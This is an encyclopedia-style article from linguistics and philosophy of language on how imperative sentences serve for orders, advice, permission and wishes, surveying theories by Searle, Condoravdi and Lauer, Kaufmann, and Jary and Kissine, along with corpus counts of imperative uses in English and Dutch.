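# Non-command uses of imperative sentences: advice, permission, wishes and recipes

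## What imperative sentences are used to do

The imperative is the grammatical type of sentences like "Open the window" and "Take the train". In English, its main mark is the missing subject. Two other major sentence types are the declarative ("You are on time") and the interrogative ("Are you on time?"). The name "imperative" comes from the Latin *imperare*, to command, but imperatives have uses besides giving orders, the one most people think of first. A mother who answers a restless child with "Okay, go out and play" is giving permission, and someone who writes "Get well soon!" on a card is expressing a wish. Linguists and philosophers of language have long puzzled over how one grammatical form can serve for orders, advice, permission and good wishes, and they still disagree about what an imperative means.

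### Form, force and content

Linguists identify an imperative by its form, not by what a speaker does with it. Kaufmann's survey *Imperative clauses* gives the sentence "Read this book!" in several languages. Japanese marks it with a special verb ending, Korean with a particle at the end of the clause, and German with a verb form that moves to the front. To find imperatives in a new language, linguists look for the sentences that speakers typically use to give orders and make requests, then classify other sentences by whether they have the same marking. By this test, "Get well soon!" is an imperative, while "The assignment must be in my mailbox by noon" is not, even when a lecturer uses it to impose an obligation on a class. Logicians and philosophers of action often apply the word to any expression of a command, so much of their work on imperatives is about commanding rather than a kind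 of sentence.

A *speech act* is what a speaker does in uttering a sentence. A manager might say "Take the train" to an employee who has asked for a taxi on expenses. A passer-by might say it to a visitor who wants to know how to get to San Francisco. A father might say "All right, take the train" to a daughter who has been asking to travel on her own. In each case, the imperative is fulfilled if the addressee takes the train, and this is its *content*. The *force* differs, since the manager gives an order, the passer-by gives advice, and the father gives permission.

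The philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), writes an utterance's force (F) and content (p) as F(p). On his account, the most important part of force is the point, or purpose, of the act. Force also depends on how strongly the speaker presses the point (suggesting or insisting, for example) and on the relative status of speaker and hearer. A general who asks a private to clean up the room is very probably giving an order, while a private who asks a general to do so is making a request or a suggestion.

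Speech acts also differ in what Searle calls direction of fit, which he explains with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife gave him, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in the cart. If both lists say bacon but the man has picked up pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing the word on his list. The shopper can't, because his list sets out what he is to buy, while the detective's records what he bought. Orders and requests are like the shopper's list, and statements are like the detective's.

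With these parts Searle defines a *directive* as an attempt by the speaker to get the hearer to do something. The attempt may be modest, as in an invitation, or fierce, as when the speaker insists. In his symbols:

! ↑ W (H does A)

The exclamation mark stands for the speaker's attempt to get the hearer to act, and the upward arrow means that the world is supposed to change to match the words. W stands for the want or wish the speaker expresses, sincerely or not. The content in brackets is that the hearer, H, does some future action, A.

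The manager's order fits this definition well, but the father's permission does not. Searle lists *permit* among the verbs for directives, along with *invite* and *advise*, though he grants that giving permission removes a restriction and is not strictly trying to get someone to do something. *Advise* is hard to classify for a different reason: it can be used for a directive, as in "I advise you to leave", or for a statement, as in "Passengers are hereby advised that the train will be late".

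### One form, many acts

Susan Schmerling discussed the mismatch between the imperative form and its supposed function in "How Imperatives Are Special, And How They Aren't" (Chicago Linguistic Society, 1982). According to the linguists Condoravdi and Lauer in *Imperatives* (2012), she observed that speakers use the form to direct people, but also to advise, permit, concede, offer, invite and express a bare wish. Magdalena Schwager, who now publishes as Magdalena Kaufmann, named the problem functional inhomogeneity in 2006. Condoravdi and Lauer call it functional heterogeneity in *Performing A Wish* (2009).

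Imperatives have a similar range of uses in other languages, so the range needs more explanation than a quirk of English would. Kaufmann finds it stable across languages, including some that mark the imperative more distinctly than English does, such as German, Japanese, Korean and Bulgarian. Kaufmann (2019), in *Imperatives*, rejects the idea that English has several imperatives that merely sound alike, one for ordering and another for wishing, the way *bank* is two words, because the same coincidence would have to occur in language after language. Jary and Kissine (2014), whose book draws on a large set of languages, describe the relation between the form and its many uses as still unclear.

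Greek speakers use the subjunctive rather than the imperative for wishes. Condoravdi and Lauer read this gap as support for the view that imperative wishes, in languages that allow them, derive from the meaning of the imperative. Presumably they reason that if such wishes were only a playful extension of the form's use, Greek speakers could use them too.

Some other uses occur in fewer languages. With the particle *mal* and a stressed subject, German speakers can turn an imperative into a dare, roughly "YOU try touching a hot stove, and then we can talk". Japanese speakers can use the imperative form to reproach someone for not having come to school yesterday. It is safer to leave these uses out of a general theory than to leave out permission or advice, which occur in nearly all languages and need no special particle.

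Kaufmann observes that someone who orders "Close the door!" conveys a preference for the door being closed, and assumes that the addressee can close it, would not necessarily have done so anyway, and will now try. Any of these might be part of the meaning of the imperative form, but each is missing from some imperatives. A parent who gives in with "Ok, then go to the damn party!" conveys no preference for the child going. A parent who hears a crash and thinks "Please don't have broken another vase!" has a preference but makes none of the three assumptions, because the vase is already either whole or broken.

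### Four groups of uses

Condoravdi and Lauer sort the uses with a shorter list. They say that an utterance of "Leave!" has a content (the addressee leaves), conveys that the speaker wants this to happen, and acts as an inducement to the addressee to leave. The list omits obligation. A sergeant's order creates an obligation because soldiers have to comply when a sergeant tries to get them to do something, not because of the grammar of the imperative. Orders, requests and pleas can then count as one kind of act in different social settings. The uses fall into four groups, depending on whether the speaker wants the content to come about and whether the utterance induces the addressee to act.

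| Group | Example | Does the speaker convey a desire for the content? | Does the utterance induce the addressee to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives | "Stand at attention!" | Yes | Yes |
| Wishes | "Get well soon!" | Yes | No |
| Permissions, offers and invitations | "Okay, go out and play." | No | Only by way of a desire the addressee may already have |
| Disinterested advice | "Take the train that leaves from over there." | No | No; any motive comes from the addressee's own goal |

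Directives include warnings ("Don't touch the hot plate!"), requests ("Hand me the salt, please") and pleas ("Please, lend me the money!"). A doctor's "Take these pills for a week" is advice, but it is also a directive, because the doctor shares the patient's goal of recovery and so wants the patient to take the pills.

Wishes include curses ("Drop dead!") and sentences with no addressee, such as "Please, don't rain!". In one example, a person on the way to a blind date thinks "Be blond!" about somebody who cannot hear it. The speaker clearly wants something but is not trying to get anyone to act. Condoravdi and Lauer add that speakers use imperatives this way only when everyone takes for granted that the addressee, if there is one, cannot affect the outcome. They want a theory to explain this restriction as well as allow for wishes.

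With permissions, offers and invitations, the desire is the addressee's rather than the speaker's. "Have a cookie, if you like" responds to something the addressee wants or might want, and conveys that the speaker does not mind. A child who is told she may run outside does so because she wants to play. Among the finer types Kaufmann distinguishes are acquiescence, as in "Sure, go ahead. Open it", said to someone who has asked about a window, and concession, as in the exasperated parent's remark about the party. The types differ in how far both parties already know what the addressee wants, and in whether the speaker is reluctant.

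In the standard example of disinterested advice, a man in a Palo Alto street asks a stranger how to get to San Francisco, and the stranger points to the station and tells him to take the train that leaves in ten minutes. It makes no difference to the stranger whether the man goes. The answers to the two questions in the table are much the same for this group as for permissions, but the groups differ in what the addressee wants beforehand. The child already wants to do what her mother permits, whereas the traveller wants to be in San Francisco and may not have thought of the train until the stranger mentioned it.

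Some examples don't fit clearly into one group. Kaufmann thinks the advertisement "Win a drum!" is probably an invitation to enter a game, but it also resembles a wish in that nobody can win a drum at will.

Condoravdi and Lauer conclude from this variety that whatever the imperative form conveys by linguistic convention, it must convey in every use. Under this rule, wishes are evidence against including inducement in the meaning, and disinterested advice is evidence, at least on its face, against including the speaker's desire. Applied strictly, the rule might leave only the content. A theorist who wants to keep more can answer that the mother in the doorway does favour her child's playing outside, in some sense weaker than wanting it.

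### Reporting the act afterwards

When people report an imperative to someone else, they have to choose a verb, and that verb shows the imperative's force. Condoravdi and Lauer pair each of their examples with such a report: "He warned me not to touch the hot plate", "He advised me to take the pills for a week", "He allowed me to go out and play", "He wished me to get well soon". In the three conversations about the train, the listeners all heard the same words, but the employee will say that the manager ordered her to take it, the visitor that a passer-by advised him to, and the daughter that her father allowed her to. Swapping these verbs would misdescribe what happened.

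Searle calls verbs a good but not certain guide to kinds of speech act. *Insist* and *suggest* mark only how strongly a speaker presses a point, and *announce* marks a manner of speaking. So although the reports show that hearers do not take every imperative as an order, they do not establish how many distinct acts there are.

Kaufmann, building on work by Irene Heim, uses a stricter test to check whether the other uses might be orders in disguise. People often perform one speech act by way of another. Someone who asks "Can you pass me the salt?" can later say, "I requested the salt by asking if they could pass it." Imperatives can work the same way. If a boy asks for chocolate and his parent replies "Finish your pasta", the parent can truly report having denied the request by ordering him to finish his pasta. But if a woman tells a stranger to take the A-train to Harlem, it is absurd to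 report that "She advised him to take the A-train by ordering him to do so." It is also absurd to report that somebody expressed a wish by giving an order. Advice and wishes are therefore direct uses of the imperative, and the simplest version of the idea that every imperative is at bottom an order fails. The test does not rule out a subtler version that doesn't require the adviser to issue an order.

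### What a speaker cannot do with an imperative

According to Condoravdi and Lauer, a speaker cannot use a plain imperative to assert that its content is true or to promise that it will become true. Someone who is told "Stay out of trouble!" cannot report this as "He claimed that I would stay out of trouble", and someone who is told "Be at the airport at noon!" cannot report it as "He promised me that I would be at the airport at noon". In their 2009 talk, Condoravdi and Lauer also say that a speaker cannot use a plain imperative to make a threat.

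Kaufmann (2022) illustrates the puzzle by comparing "Open the window" with "You will open the window". A speaker can use "You will open the window" to make a prediction or, in a stern enough voice, to give an order. "Open the window" can easily be used to give an order but can't be used to make a prediction, so "That's not true" is not a sensible reply to "Close the window!".

The rule that imperatives cannot be used to assert is most surprising for disinterested advice. The stranger in Palo Alto is passing on information, and "The train over there goes to San Francisco" would have served nearly the same purpose. Kaufmann notes that Searle himself, in later work with Daniel Vanderveken, classed neutral advice as a kind of assertion. Still, the traveller could call the sentence about the train's destination false, but not "Take the train".

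The content of the imperative cannot explain these limits. "You will take the train" asserts exactly what "Take the train" has as its content. A promise can also concern the addressee's actions rather than the speaker's. Searle interprets "I promise that Henry will be here on Wednesday" as a promise to see to it that Henry comes, and a speaker can promise in the same way that *you* will be at the airport at noon. Direction of fit explains only some of these limits. It separates imperatives from assertions, but promises have the same direction of fit as orders: in both, the world is to match the words, so something else must rule out promises.

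"Believe me when I say that I don't like broccoli" is an apparent counterexample to the rule that imperatives cannot be used to assert their content. The speaker conveys, and arguably asserts, a dislike of broccoli. But the content of the imperative is that the addressee believes the speaker, and the speaker has not asserted that.

Condoravdi and Lauer look for a single meaning of the imperative that, given the facts of a conversation, accounts for all of its uses and no others. A list of permitted acts, such as ordering, requesting, advising and wishing, would match the facts, but it would not explain why Korean and German speakers use their imperatives in nearly the same ways, or why promising is missing in both languages. If the single meaning includes an attempt to direct the addressee, orders are easy to explain and wishes are hard. If it includes little beyond the content, the variety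 is no surprise, but something else has to make "Stand at attention!" an order and keep "Be at the airport at noon!" from ever being a promise. Theories disagree about which part of what an imperative conveys belongs to the meaning of the form and which part comes from the situation.

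## The view that directing people is the basic function

The most obvious explanation for the range of uses is that the imperative is a form for directing people, and that permissions, wishes and the other uses are extensions of this. Several facts support this view. Linguists use orders and requests to identify the imperative in an unfamiliar language. The person who is to act is nearly always the addressee. And when the verb does not describe an action, hearers supply one, so "Know the answer" is understood as "Make sure you know the answer". However, the view is difficult to state in a way that covers more than orders.

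### Rules and hidden orders

Wittgenstein distinguished what a picture depicts from what people use it for, and the philosopher Erik Stenius, whose 1967 account Kaufmann summarises, divided sentences in the same way. "You open the window", "Do you open the window?" and "Open the window" share a *sentence radical*, the state of affairs they depict, which corresponds to content. They differ in a *modal element*, whose meaning Stenius gave as a rule. For declaratives, the rule is to produce the sentence only if its radical is true. For imperatives, it is to respond by making the radical true.

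The first rule applies to speakers but the second applies to hearers, which causes problems. A private who refuses to clean the latrines disobeys the sergeant without misusing English. A child who hears "Okay, go out and play" and stays indoors has broken no rule, and nobody can simply get well in response to "Get well soon!" The second rule also does not specify when a speaker may use an imperative, so it does not help distinguish orders from advice.

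Gerald Gazdar raised a different problem in 1981, about questions. "Who read something?", "What did someone read?" and "Who read what?" would all have the radical of "Someone read something", and all three are requests for information, so on Stenius's scheme they should mean the same thing. This problem does not affect the rule for imperatives, but it removes much of the appeal of a scheme meant to cover every sentence type with a shared core and a rule.

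According to the *performative analysis*, "Open the door" means "I order you to open the door". Jerrold Katz and Paul Postal (1964) and John Ross (1970) held that the grammatical structure of the short sentence contains unpronounced words for the speaker, the hearer and the ordering. They pointed to pronouns and adverbs that seem to need these words. David Lewis (1970) left the grammar unchanged and added this material when interpreting the sentence. In both versions, "Open the door" is true if and only if the speaker orders the addressee to open it, so imperatives have truth conditions, which had worked well in the study of declaratives.

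The flaw in this analysis is clearest when it is applied to declaratives. "The earth is flat" would then mean "I assert that the earth is flat", which is true whenever somebody asserts it. Lewis noticed this himself and treated declaratives differently. According to Kaufmann, the analysis describes what a speaker does with a sentence instead of what the sentence encodes. It also wrongly implies that a hearer could answer an imperative with "That's true".

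The analysis also uses the wrong verb for most of the uses. The stranger in Palo Alto, for example, does not order the traveller to take the train. Replacing "order" with "advise" or "permit" where needed would give the imperative a separate meaning for each use. Charlow (2011) instead keeps a single directive meaning and holds that context blocks parts of it that conflict with what people already know. Kaufmann objects that this does not explain which act the speaker then performs. If the mother in the doorway plainly does not want her child to play outside, the context can cancel the part of the meaning that expresses such a wish, but that does not explain why the rest amounts to permission.

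### Directing as giving a reason to act

A better version of the view needs a definition of directing that covers advice and permission. *When terminology matters* (Jary and Kissine 2016) offers one by dropping the speaker's attempt and desire from Searle's definition. On the resulting definition, an utterance is a directive with content *p* if and only if it is mutually manifest in the context that the utterance gives the addressee a reason to make *p* true.

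"Mutually manifest" means, roughly, plain to everyone in the conversation. The condition is needed because people can give each other reasons by accident. A guest who remarks that it is nearly midnight may give another guest a reason to phone for a taxi, but the remark is not a directive unless both of them can see it as giving that reason. The reason need not be decisive. The traveller in Palo Alto now has a reason to take the train, but he may still prefer the bus.

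Jary and Kissine, in *Mood and the Analysis of Imperative Sentences*, distinguish orders, requests and advice by what makes the utterance a reason to act. If the addressee has a reason to act because the speaker has authority in the matter, the utterance is an order. It is a request if the reason is that the speaker wants the thing done, and advice if the speaker evidently believes that the action would benefit the addressee. "Take the train" can therefore be an order from a manager and advice from a passer-by without having two meanings.

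Permission is harder to count as directive. The daughter already wanted to take the train, so her father's permission seems more to remove a reason against going than to give her a reason to go. Jary and Kissine count permission as directive because a directive may add just one more reason to those the addressee already has. They define the class this broadly because the imperative has the same wide range of uses in nearly all languages, and a narrower definition would leave it with two unrelated typical functions in most of them. Some languages have special forms for permission or warnings (they cite an estimate that about a tenth have a form for warnings), but Jary and Kissine know of no clear case where speakers cannot also use the imperative. They admit that existing grammars often don't settle the point. They exclude good wishes from the class, as a peripheral use that varies from language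 to language.

### Finding the imperative in other languages

Jary and Kissine need this wide notion of a directive in order to say which sentences in a language are imperatives. They treat the imperative as a *comparative concept*, a category that linguists define by function so that they can compare languages with different grammars. They build the definition up in steps:

1. An imperative is a sentence type whose prototypical function is to give the hearer a reason to act. This lets in too much, since "Will you close the door?" and "You are leaving now" can also direct people.
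2. Giving a reason to act must be its *only* prototypical function. This excludes ordinary questions and statements, but arguably not "Can you …?", which has become a standard way to make requests.
3. The type must suit the full range of directives. "Can you close the door?" works as a request or a command but hardly as advice or permission, whereas "Close the door" works as all four.
4. All its forms must match the second-person form in grammar. French *faisons-le* ("let's do it") passes, because it has no subject and puts the pronoun after the verb, as French commands do. English "let's" has a grammar of its own and fails.

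By this definition, a language can have an imperative without any special verb ending. Canela-Krahô, an Amazonian language, has one because speakers leave out the subject only when they are directing someone. Other languages have none. In Nunggubuyu, an Australian language, the same sentence can mean "You sit down" or "Sit down". A Vietnamese sentence can mean "You will carry this bag", "You carried this bag" or "Carry this bag". Vietnamese does have a particle for commands, *đi*, but speakers use it only informally and not for the whole range of directives.

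Speakers of Vietnamese and Nunggubuyu give orders and advice without a dedicated imperative form. This is awkward for any theory that treats directives without an imperative as indirect, because every directive in these languages would then be indirect.

### How often imperatives are orders

If the basic function of imperatives is to direct people, we would expect most imperatives in real usage to do that. In *The imperative in English*, Takahashi (2011) counted 1,774 bare imperatives in four mystery novels by contemporary American authors, compared with 113 indirect directives of all kinds, such as "Could you give me a hand?". This is good evidence against the common claim that English speakers avoid imperatives out of politeness, at least in fictional dialogue. It does not show what share of the 1,774 were orders.

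Stefanowitsch and Gries (2003), in *Collostructions*, ranked verbs in the British part of the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing. The ranking was based on how much more often each verb occurs in the imperative than its overall frequency would predict. Only a third of the top fifteen were verbs for actions with a useful result, as in the textbook example "Pass the salt!" The list began with *let*, *see*, *look*, *listen* and *worry* (always in "don't worry"). *Fold* and *process* were also on it, but each came from a single text, with sentences like "Fold the short edge to the centre". Stefanowitsch and Gries concluded that the typical examples sound more like suggestions or advice than commands, and that the hearer is usually the one who benefits. Still, a ranking of verbs is indirect evidence, since "Listen!" can be an order, a plea or a way of starting a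 sentence.

In *A three-fold approach to the imperative in English and Dutch*, Van Olmen (2019) classified the speech acts performed by 708 imperatives from about 355,000 words of British conversation and 217 from about 170,000 words of Dutch. He left out fixed expressions such as "look" in "Look, I'm not that hungry", and used Bernard De Clerck's categories. In *willful* directives, the speaker presses for something that typically benefits him or her. *Non-willful* directives are weaker and typically benefit the addressee.

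| Category | Typical acts | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willful directive | Orders, requests, pleas | 33.9% | 42.4% |
| Non-willful directive | Advice, suggestions, warnings | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| Commissive directive | Permissions, offers, invitations | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Expressive directive | Reassurance, apologies, wonder | 11.0% | 6.5% |
| Mixed expressive | Good wishes, curses | 0.4% | 1.4% |
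| Non-directive | Imperatives inside assertions | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Ambiguous | More than one of the above | 13.0% | 14.7% |
| Indeterminate | Context too unclear | 3.7% | 2.3% |

Orders are a minority in both languages. Even in English they make up less than the 34% of imperatives classed as willful, because that category also includes requests, pleas and expressions like "wait" that speakers use to keep their turn. But the first three categories together, which come close to what Jary and Kissine mean by directives, make up about 72% of the English imperatives and 75% of the Dutch ones. So the counts support the view that directing is the typical use only if advice counts as directing. Wishes, which matter so much to the theoretical debate, occurred three times in each sample. But the corpus consists of dialogue, so it has little bearing on wishes in greeting cards or on recipes.

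The proportions also depend on how the researcher sorts the cases. Jary and Kissine cite Van Olmen's 2011 doctoral dissertation as finding fewer orders and requests than pieces of advice and suggestions. In his recount of the English data, the willful directives are slightly more numerous, at 240 to 226. One likely reason is that the recount includes some turn-keeping expressions he had previously excluded.

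Takahashi handles doubtful cases by scoring each imperative instead of naming the act it performs. He adds up six parameters: how much the speaker wants the action, whether the addressee can do it, the speaker's power over the addressee, the cost to the addressee, who benefits, and how far the addressee is obliged to comply. Totals run from −7 to +10. "Tell me about it" scores +4 or +5 between colleagues when one is having a bad day, +6 or +7 from a teacher to a pupil, and between 0 and −3 as an ironic way of saying "I know". By his criterion, an imperative is more prototypical if desire, benefit and obligation are each at least +1. Both sincere examples fall short because they score 0 for benefit. That score is odd, since the person having the bad day gains from talking.

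In a 2012 book, Takahashi claimed that at least 84% of the imperatives in four novels scored +3 or more. Van Olmen tested the claim on 150 randomly chosen imperatives from each of his corpora, giving each a lowest and a highest plausible score. These averaged +4.2 and +5.8 in English, and +4.8 and +6.4 in Dutch. He takes this as confirmation, although an average above +3 does not show that 84% of cases reach +3. The threshold is also low, since an imperative reaches +3 if the speaker mildly wants something, the addressee can do it and there is some slight obligation. "Pass the sour cream please", from one of the conversations, scores between +6 and +8. Power scores averaged close to zero in both languages because most speakers were talking to equals.

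### From typical use to meaning

Counts like these can show which uses of the imperative are typical, but not which use its meaning encodes. In Van Olmen's English data, *hang* is the verb most strongly associated with the imperative, almost entirely because people say "hang on" to keep their turn in a conversation. No one would conclude that keeping one's turn is part of what the imperative means. Van Olmen nevertheless thinks a theory of the imperative should explain why some directive uses are more typical than others, and he criticises Jary and Kissine's "reason to act" for putting advice on the same level as orders.

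In his comparison of private conversations, English speakers used non-willful imperatives more than three and a half times as often per word as Dutch speakers did. He suggests that the English and Dutch imperatives may differ in meaning, but also that Dutch speakers may use modal verbs such as *moeten* ("must") where English speakers use an imperative. If so, the frequency of a use depends partly on what other forms a language has for the same purpose, and a theory of the imperative's meaning need not predict that frequency.

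The main objection to treating directing as the basic function of imperatives is that wishes do not direct anyone. It relies on Condoravdi and Lauer's rule that a conventional effect must be present in every use. Jary and Kissine reply that a prototypical function does not exclude other functions. Declaratives are typically used to make statements, but an officer who says "You will clean the latrines" can be giving an order directly, not by way of a statement, and a soldier who answers "That's true" has misunderstood. In the same way, an imperative can directly express a wish even though its typical function is to direct people.

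The reply convincingly defends Jary and Kissine's definition, which is meant to pick out a sentence type, not to state its meaning. The reply does not show that directive force is part of that meaning, and they don't claim that it does. The only feature they expect imperatives everywhere to have is *potentiality*, which means that the content must be neither already settled as true nor ruled out. For example, it is odd to tell a seated person to sit down, or a completely bald man to comb his hair. The same limit holds when no one is directing anyone, as in "Win the lottery and you'll never have to work again", so potentiality passes Condoravdi and Lauer's test.

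But potentiality is too weak to explain why imperatives are so good for directing people and useless for making assertions. Jary and Kissine raise the same objection to Wilson and Sperber's proposal that imperatives present their content as both potential and desirable, since a speaker could also assert that something is potential and desirable. Their own explanation is psychological. They argue that beliefs alone lead only to more beliefs, so the mind must also contain *action representations*, which can set off movement. Suppose that you and an exact duplicate are standing in front of a closed door. Both of you can believe that the door is closed, but each of you can fulfil an intention to open it only by opening it yourself. An action representation therefore belongs to one person, and it needs no part that stands for the agent.

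Jary and Kissine propose that imperatives are specially suited to produce representations of this kind in the addressee. This would explain why imperatives can do without a subject. It would also explain why they cannot be assertions, because an assertion offers content that several people can share. Presumably it would rule out promises as well, since a promise commits the speaker, not the addressee, to act. When a child on the way to apologise to someone mutters "Please be out", there is no addressee to form an intention, so there is no longer any pressure to read the sentence as a call to action.

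This is the strongest form of the view, because it connects the imperative closely with action while still leaving room for wishes. However, it requires a convention that has no effect in some uses. Jary and Kissine can accept this, since they can independently explain why the convention has no effect when nobody is there to act on the words. Anyone who holds to Condoravdi and Lauer's rule will want something that the speaker conveys in every use, whether a sergeant is addressing a squad or someone is speaking to an empty doorstep.

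## The view that imperatives express a preference

A sergeant who shouts "Stand at attention!" and a child who mutters "Please be out" on a doorstep both favour what their words describe. A theory based on favouring therefore explains wishes more easily than one based on directing, but it makes advice and permission harder to explain. Its proponents have to decide who must favour the content and what counts as favouring it.

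### Desirable to whom?

In *Mood and the analysis of non-declarative sentences*, Wilson and Sperber (1988) proposed that an imperative presents its content as possible and as desirable to someone, whom the hearer identifies from context. "Stand up!", used as a command, presents the action as desirable to the speaker, while "Take paracetamol", used as advice, presents it as desirable to the hearer. Permission also presents the action as desirable to the hearer, so a friend can say "Go ahead. Marry her. But you'll regret it" without wanting the wedding to happen.

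Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Relevance*, consider a simpler account on which imperatives express the speaker's desires, just as statements express the speaker's beliefs. This account fits a driver who says "Pretend you didn't see me" to a traffic warden. But when a man asks the way to the station and a woman tells him to turn right at the traffic lights, he need not assume that she cares whether he does. Sperber and Wilson argue that a request presents an action as desirable to the speaker, while advice presents it as desirable to the hearer. The hearer only has to recognise which of them the action is desirable to. He need not also classify the sentence as a request or as advice, just as a tennis player can return a lob without classifying it as a lob.

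The desire can even belong to someone outside the conversation. A dog owner who says "Keep my dog off his garden, he tells me. As if I could" is reporting what a neighbour wants and isn't asking the listener to do anything.

Jary and Kissine argue that this account allows too much. It does not rule out assertions, and it does not explain why "Win the lottery" cannot be a good wish. Winning is possible and desirable, but they judge that the sentence can only tell the addressee to do something that will ensure a win. They trace both problems to the assumption that understanding an utterance always means forming a belief. But they accept something close to Wilson and Sperber's account for bystanders, who understand an order by forming a belief about what the speaker is telling someone else to do.

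### Preferences that guide action

Condoravdi and Lauer avoid some of this freedom by always tying the preference to the speaker. In their 2009 talk, they pointed out that people can perform various speech acts by stating a desire, and they used such statements as a guide to imperatives. In the 2012 paper, however, the preference is not an ordinary desire.

People have desires, inclinations, moral principles and obligations of varying importance, and these often conflict. Someone may want rain tomorrow because it would cancel a picnic, but also want a dry day for a hike. Condoravdi and Lauer represent each source of a person's preferences as a *preference structure*, a pair written ⟨P, ≤⟩. P is a set of propositions that the person would like to be true, and ≤ is an ordering that ranks some of them above others. The ordering can be partial, so the person need not have decided whether avoiding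 the picnic matters more than the hike.

But nobody can act on a preference for two incompatible things. To decide what to do, a person has to combine all these structures into one that is *consistent*, which Condoravdi and Lauer define as follows:

For any X ⊆ P, if ⋂X = ∅, there are p, q ∈ X such that p < q.

X is any group of propositions from P, and ⋂X is the set of possible situations in which all of them are true. If there are no such situations, at least one proposition in the group must rank below another. So the person with the picnic and the hike must rank one outcome above the other. The same applies to larger groups. If a woman would like to finish a report tonight, have dinner with a friend and be in bed by ten, and can manage any two of these but not all three, at least one must rank below another.

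The combined structure is the person's *effective preference structure*. A person A has an *effective preference* for p, written EP(A, p), if p is a maximal element of this structure, meaning that nothing ranks above it. All of a person's effective preferences can be satisfied together, because if the top-ranked propositions could not all be true, the definition would require one of them to rank below another. *Iffy Endorsements* (Kaufmann and Kaufmann 2021) describes a later version of the theory that also requires each preference to be realistic, meaning that the person's own information does not rule it out.

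An effective preference can be weak. Someone who mildly prefers the blue mug to the red one has an effective preference for the blue mug, provided nothing outranks it. But the preference must be able to guide what the person does. If my effective preference is to be at the airport at noon tomorrow, I will set an alarm, get up when it rings, and take the train rather than the bus or ask someone for a ride.

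### What the speaker commits to

Other people cannot see a speaker's preferences, but they can hear what the speaker says. Condoravdi and Lauer therefore define imperatives in terms of *public commitment*. They write PEP(A, p) to mean that A is publicly committed to act as though p were a maximal element of A's effective preference structure. Their proposal is that uttering an imperative with content p has this effect:

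PEP(speaker, p)

A speaker who says "Take the train" becomes committed to acting as though he or she had an effective preference for the addressee to take the train. The speaker may not really have this preference, just as someone who makes a statement may not believe it. An imperative does not assert that its content is true, because it commits the speaker to a preference for that content and not to a belief in it.

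They first consider a stronger version, in which the speaker is committed to preferring that the *addressee* have an effective preference for p. This works well for orders but not for "Please, don't rain!", which has no addressee capable of having preferences. They therefore leave the addressee out of the imperative's meaning and rely on the situation to bring the addressee in.

The weaker version has a problem with promises. If "Be at the airport at noon!" commits me to a preference that you be there at noon, it also commits me to acting on that preference, so the sentence might serve as a promise to get you there. To prevent this, Condoravdi and Lauer add a second condition, that the speaker takes it to be possible and desirable that the content can come about without the speaker doing anything more after speaking.

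This condition still allows the speaker to help. "Be at the airport at noon! If necessary, I can give you a ride" is natural. But nobody could say "Be in the conference room in three minutes!" just to make the addressee sit still while the speaker carries him there. In the extreme case, the utterance alone is enough to bring about the content, as when someone with supernatural powers says "Rise from the dead, Lazarus!"

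The theory needs the condition to rule out promises, but the condition does not follow from the idea of an effective preference. Condoravdi and Lauer state it only informally and leave open whether it is another commitment, something the speaker signals, or a requirement for using an imperative appropriately. Their explanation of why imperatives cannot be promises is therefore less secure than their explanation of why imperatives cannot be assertions.

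They also adopt Magdalena Kaufmann's earlier requirement that the speaker must think the content might or might not come true. This is close to what Jary and Kissine call potentiality.

### From a preference to an order

Nothing in this meaning mentions an attempt to get someone to act. Suppose a woman says "Close the window!" to a man sitting beside it. On Condoravdi and Lauer's account, her utterance becomes a directive through the following steps:

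1. Her utterance publicly commits her to an effective preference for his closing the window.
2. Both of them take it for granted that she will not bring this about herself.
3. She believes that he will not close the window by accident, so it will happen only if he comes to have an effective preference for closing it.
4. If she really has the preference she is committed to, she must also prefer that he come to have one.
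5. He can follow this reasoning, and he concludes that she spoke in order to convey it.

So the man concludes that she is trying to get him to close the window, which is what Searle calls a directive. Steps 2 and 3 depend on the situation and are not part of the sentence's meaning. They are easy to satisfy in this example, because only the man can make it true that *he* closes the window. "Be at the airport at noon!" depends more on context, because somebody else might take the addressee there. If the addressee cannot influence the outcome, as with the weather, the reasoning stops at step 3 and the sentence expresses only a wish.

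Further facts about the situation determine what kind of directive an imperative is. Condoravdi and Lauer infer these from the verbs people use to report directives. *Request* and *plead* imply that the action would benefit the speaker. The speaker presumes that a requested action does not conflict with what the addressee already prefers, but that an action they plead for probably does. *Warn* implies that the addressee would be worse off by not complying and can control whether that happens. *Order* implies that the speaker presumes to have authority over the addressee.

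As with the sergeant's order, an obligation arises only if the speaker has this authority. "Close the window!" obliges the man to close it if the woman is his commanding officer, but he is free to refuse if she is a fellow passenger on a train. Condoravdi and Lauer therefore reject the view, which they attribute to David Lewis, that imperatives create obligations by linguistic convention.

### Incompatible imperatives

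Condoravdi and Lauer's evidence for effective preferences comes partly from imperatives that a speaker cannot sensibly combine. The linguist Paul Portner noticed that it is odd to order a child "Stay inside all day!" and then suggest "Since you enjoy the nice weather, go out and play a little bit." The speaker seems to have changed their mind, even though one sentence is an order and the other a suggestion.

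Condoravdi and Lauer find the same effect with other combinations, even when time passes between the two utterances. If a parent says "Stay inside all day!" in the morning and later says "Okay, go outside and play in the afternoon!", the permission partly withdraws the order. In "Okay, stay out late but be sure to be back by 1!", the command limits the permission.

These examples alone would not show much, since it is pointless to try to get somebody to do two incompatible things. Wishes provide better evidence, because they don't try to get anybody to do anything. It is incoherent to say "Please, rain tomorrow so the picnic gets cancelled!" and then "Please, don't rain tomorrow so I can go hiking!" The speaker sounds as if they are wavering. Yet a speaker can sensibly say that they want rain because of the picnic and also want it to stay dry because of the hike. The definition predicts this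 difference between the imperatives and the statement of desire, since ordinary desires can conflict in this way but effective preferences cannot.

Wilson and Sperber's account has more difficulty here because it does not require the two imperatives to be compatible. Staying inside could be desirable to the parent while going out is desirable to the child. Condoravdi and Lauer require effective preferences to be consistent because people need consistent preferences in order to act, so they do not need a separate rule for imperatives.

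This reason is less convincing for the weather, because nobody has to decide whether it will rain. It works only if a wish about rain belongs to the same structure as the preferences that guide a person's choices. Condoravdi and Lauer assume this in their model, where a person combines wishes and desires, among other things, into effective preferences. The need to act does not by itself explain why the two pleas are incoherent, but their incoherence is some evidence that Condoravdi and Lauer are right.

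### "I don't want you to"

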